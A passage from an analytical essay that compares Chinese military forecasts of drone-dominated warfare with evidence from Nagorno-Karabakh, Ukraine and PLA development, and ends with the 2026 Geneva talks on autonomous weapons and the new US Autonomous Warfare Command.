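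The same article gives several other reasons for the result. Azerbaijan had more troops and money than Armenia, Turkey as an ally and Israel as a supplier. With those advantages, it might well have won with ordinary aircraft. However, according to the South China Morning Post, a magazine published by China's state shipbuilder credited Armenia with the stronger conventional ground forces, which would make the drones much more important to Azerbaijan's victory. The claim about Armenia's ground forces is hard to believe, because the country had less than a third of Azerbaijan's population and a far smaller defence budget.

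Two weapons did most of the damage. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is a small armed aircraft that a crew on the ground flies and fires. The Israeli Harop circles over an area, then dives into its target and explodes. It can home in on a radar's signals by itself, or an operator can steer it by camera. The Harop is the more autonomous of the two, but homing in on radar is a narrow task that rarely involves telling soldiers from civilians. Azerbaijan also sent over old An-2 biplanes without crews, a tactic that needed no AI, to tempt Armenian air defences into firing and giving away their positions.

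Drones may have decided who won, but people still had to take the ground. The war ended within days of Azerbaijani infantry capturing the hilltop town of Shusha in close fighting, and Azerbaijan lost about 2,900 soldiers in six weeks.

Routledge's summary of *Intelligent wars* doesn't give Wu's conclusions about the conflict, but one of his translators published a view. Zhu Qichao, Chen Xi and Long Kun (2020), in *无人机作战与纳卡冲突* ("Drone Warfare and the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict"), agreed that drones played a key part in giving Azerbaijan the initiative. They put this down partly to Armenia's weak drone defences and its slowness to notice the threat. They expected drones to have more trouble turning tactical success into strategic results as other countries improved their defences.

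### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 is a much better test, because both sides have drones, jammers and air defences. Zhu and his colleagues were right about the defences, but drones became more important anyway. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, attributed 60 to 70% of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to small drones. According to *Drones in combat* (2025), from the military website SPARTANAT, these drones have made large-scale manoeuvre largely impossible.

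This comes close to the main force that the Chinese authors forecast, but the percentage is less exact than it looks. A drone often finishes off a vehicle that a mine has already stopped, which inflates the drones' share. Drones also find targets for mortars and artillery, but those losses are credited to the guns, which lowers the drones' share.

Wu's forecast has been less accurate about the need for people. Most of the drones that hit vehicles and soldiers are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers one at a time through video goggles. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones never reached their targets, with jamming among the main causes. At a failure rate of 75%, an army needs four flights on average for each drone that arrives, and each flight needs a pilot.

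Ukraine's best-known drone attack was a success for unmanned weapons, but it used about as many operators as drones. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine hit Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that its agents had smuggled close by on lorries. President Zelensky said that a corresponding number of operators took part. Ukraine's security service said that some drones that lost their signal continued along a planned route with the help of AI.

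So far, drones have therefore increased the number of operators in Ukraine. Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024. Ukrainian drone pilots usually work some kilometres behind the front, which fits the Chinese picture of machines in front and people behind. But Russian units use drones to hunt them there. Infantry still hold the positions ahead of the pilots, in smaller and more scattered groups.

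In the Chinese argument, jamming would push armies towards autonomy by cutting the link between drone and pilot. Ukraine and Russia have found two simpler solutions. One is a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which leaves no radio signal to jam. The pilot keeps full control, but the cable adds weight and can snag. The other is software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is often worst. The drone is autonomous over that distance, but the pilot has already made the most important decision by choosing the target.

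Ukraine has used drone swarms in the war, but only on a very small scale. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on a Ukrainian unit whose drones divided up an attack among themselves, using software from the firm Swarmer. The unit typically flew three drones with three people, where it would otherwise have needed nine. This is the best evidence from Ukraine that machines can displace operators, though the unit still needed one person per drone. Hu and Sun had placed small swarms in the 2050s, about 25 years later than they appeared in Ukraine.

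Weapons that choose their own targets are still rare. In November 2026, campaigners against them said that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflict zones but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their account is fairly convincing because they have every reason to stress how far such weapons have spread.

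### Xi's call and the PLA's response

In October 2022, eight months into the war in Ukraine, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 20th congress that China should speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". This made part of what Wu and others had imagined an instruction from the commander-in-chief, although Xi didn't say these forces should do most of the fighting.

The Chinese navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, ran a series explaining the phrase. Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, a translation from the US Naval War College, describe drones as a growing "effectiveness multiplier" within joint forces. This role falls short of a main force because it consists of making other forces more effective. They go further on autonomy and want intelligent drones to find, identify and attack fleeting targets on authority a commander has given beforehand, with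 no control from the rear. Zhang Long, writing in the same series, expected mixed human-machine units and swarms to become the primary way of fighting, but insisted that soldiers and ordinary people would still decide a war's outcome.

The evidence in Zhao and Su's article is poor. They cite the Soleimani strike, in which people flew the drone. They also cite "Killer Bee", a hand-sized attack robot with cameras, sensors and explosives that someone displayed at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017. It closely matches the fictional weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners showed at that conference to warn against autonomous weapons. Zhao and Su seem to have mistaken the film's weapon for a real one and used it to argue for building such weapons.

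At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the Chinese state arms firm Norinco presented its Intelligent Precision Strike System, which the PLA had tried out in an exercise. According to Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle*, the system sends out drones and builds a model of the battlefield from the data they collect. It then tracks targets, plans the strikes, passes firing data to the weapons and handles follow-up attacks. Norinco says nearly all of this is autonomous except the command to fire.

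Norinco's sales video is good evidence of what the company thinks the PLA wants to buy, but weak evidence of how the system would perform under jamming. A person still decides whether to fire, but the system handles nearly every step before that. Norinco also showed an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" that combines armoured vehicles, swarming drones and electronic warfare equipment, so its vision of the future still includes armour.

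In April 2025, Chen and Stewart found that the PLA had used swarms for reconnaissance in exercises, but there was no public evidence that its prototypes had entered full service. Reconnaissance is easier than attack because misidentifying a vehicle only wastes time. *Autonomous Battlefield* (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025) describes a bigger role for drones in simulated operations across the Taiwan Strait. The PLA relied heavily on them through several phases, ending with precision airdrops in support of an amphibious landing. The drones were essential to the plan, but its purpose was to land troops.

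### What 2026 has added

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones in a test by the National University of Defense Technology, according to OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones*. Algorithms divided the scouting and striking among the drones. The technology site 3DTested adds that the drones keep cooperating after they lose contact with their operator.

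If that holds up in combat, it would be a far bigger change than anything in Ukraine. But "control" must mean less than flying each drone. At 15 seconds a target, approving one for each drone would again take 50 minutes. Swarm II, a Chinese system that 3DTested also describes, can fly for a little over an hour, so drones like these would use most of their battery waiting for approval. The soldier could approve targets in batches or let the swarm choose, but either way he would decide much less than a Ukrainian pilot does. A test range also has no enemy trying to disrupt the swarm.

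Distance also limits swarms. Swarm II flies at up to 100 kilometres an hour, so it couldn't cross the Taiwan Strait in an hour. China's first "drone carrier", a large amphibious assault ship, began sea trials in late 2025. It could bring such drones closer, but the attack would then depend on an expensive ship again.

The PLA is developing swarms, but it also continues to buy large drones. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, describes several ground and air swarm platforms that the PLA has developed and tested, all said to use AI. It also describes heavy investment in large fixed-wing drones such as the Wing Loong-2 and GJ-11, which resemble American models and mainly do reconnaissance and precision strikes. These are sophisticated machines for long missions, and an air force can't treat hundreds of them as expendable.

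The China Aerospace Studies Institute had rated Chinese thinking on swarms as more mature than on teaming crewed and unmanned aircraft. It now judges that the air force has probably made significant progress in teaming, with combat units helping to test the methods as early as 2024. China's 2025 military parade also suggested progress. A paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies examines the redesigned stealth drone on display together with the two-seat version of the J-20 fighter, whose second crew member many analysts expect to direct drones.

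*How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, March 2026) summarized American and Taiwanese official assessments as showing that the PLA was still experimenting with AI, including in unmanned systems. The PLA could keep one or two fully operational units secret, but probably not a new main force.

### The obstacles Chinese experts named

Chinese experts have explained why progress might be slow. Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed barriers. Twenty of those came from people at PLA institutions and 16 from the defence industry. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead, while many Americans worried that China was ahead.

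The study came out in June 2024, but the articles date from 2020 to 2022, before large language models were widely used, and some of their complaints are now out of date.

| Obstacle | What the experts wrote in 2020–2022 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | It can handle only specific tasks with clear limits | Greatly eased, since general models now reason and plan across many fields |
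| Training data | China has fought no war for four decades, and exercises are too mild | Partly eased, since foreign wars supply some data |
| Communications | Jamming cuts links, and swarms need more complex networks than single drones | Partly eased, if swarms can carry on without their operator |
| Sensors and chips | Chinese sensors lag behind the best foreign ones | Chips are harder to buy since American export controls of October 2022 |
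| Trust | Nobody can fully explain or predict what neural networks do, and an enemy can fool them | No public sign of a solution |
| Testing | No one can test a weapon in every situation it may meet | No public sign of a solution |

Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the Chinese military still kept some of its data on paper. That is easy enough to fix, but the military's lack of combat experience is harder to fix. According to Defense One, Chinese commentators say that Tianji, a planning model from the firm U-Tenet, can take in live data from the war in Ukraine. That data should help software recognise Russian and Ukrainian vehicles in a field, but it will help much less against American destroyers at sea, where nobody has fought a comparable battle with drones.

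Swarms make testing harder. Bresnick points out that a manufacturer has to test each drone alone and then as part of the swarm, because drones that work individually can fail when they operate together. Better AI doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since a more capable drone can behave in more ways. The experts also warned that soldiers who distrust a system will use it badly or not at all.

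### Rules and commands

Governments have been slower to regulate autonomous weapons than engineers have been to build them. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to start negotiating rules that would prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this one, ABC News reports. The critics included Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*.

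An expert group had been working on a draft since 2024, so the agreement mainly extends existing work. It does not limit what armies may build before 2028, and the states with the most advanced programmes have the least reason to hurry.

The United States is reorganising its forces around these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*). The command's job is to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities that are ready for operations across the services, according to Trevithick (2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*).

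Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command. This suggests that the Pentagon expects drones to spread through the army, navy and air force rather than replace any of them. The word "autonomous" in the command's name overstates what the equipment can do, since most military drones still have someone at the controls.

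*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the work and that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Geneva text isn't due until the following year.
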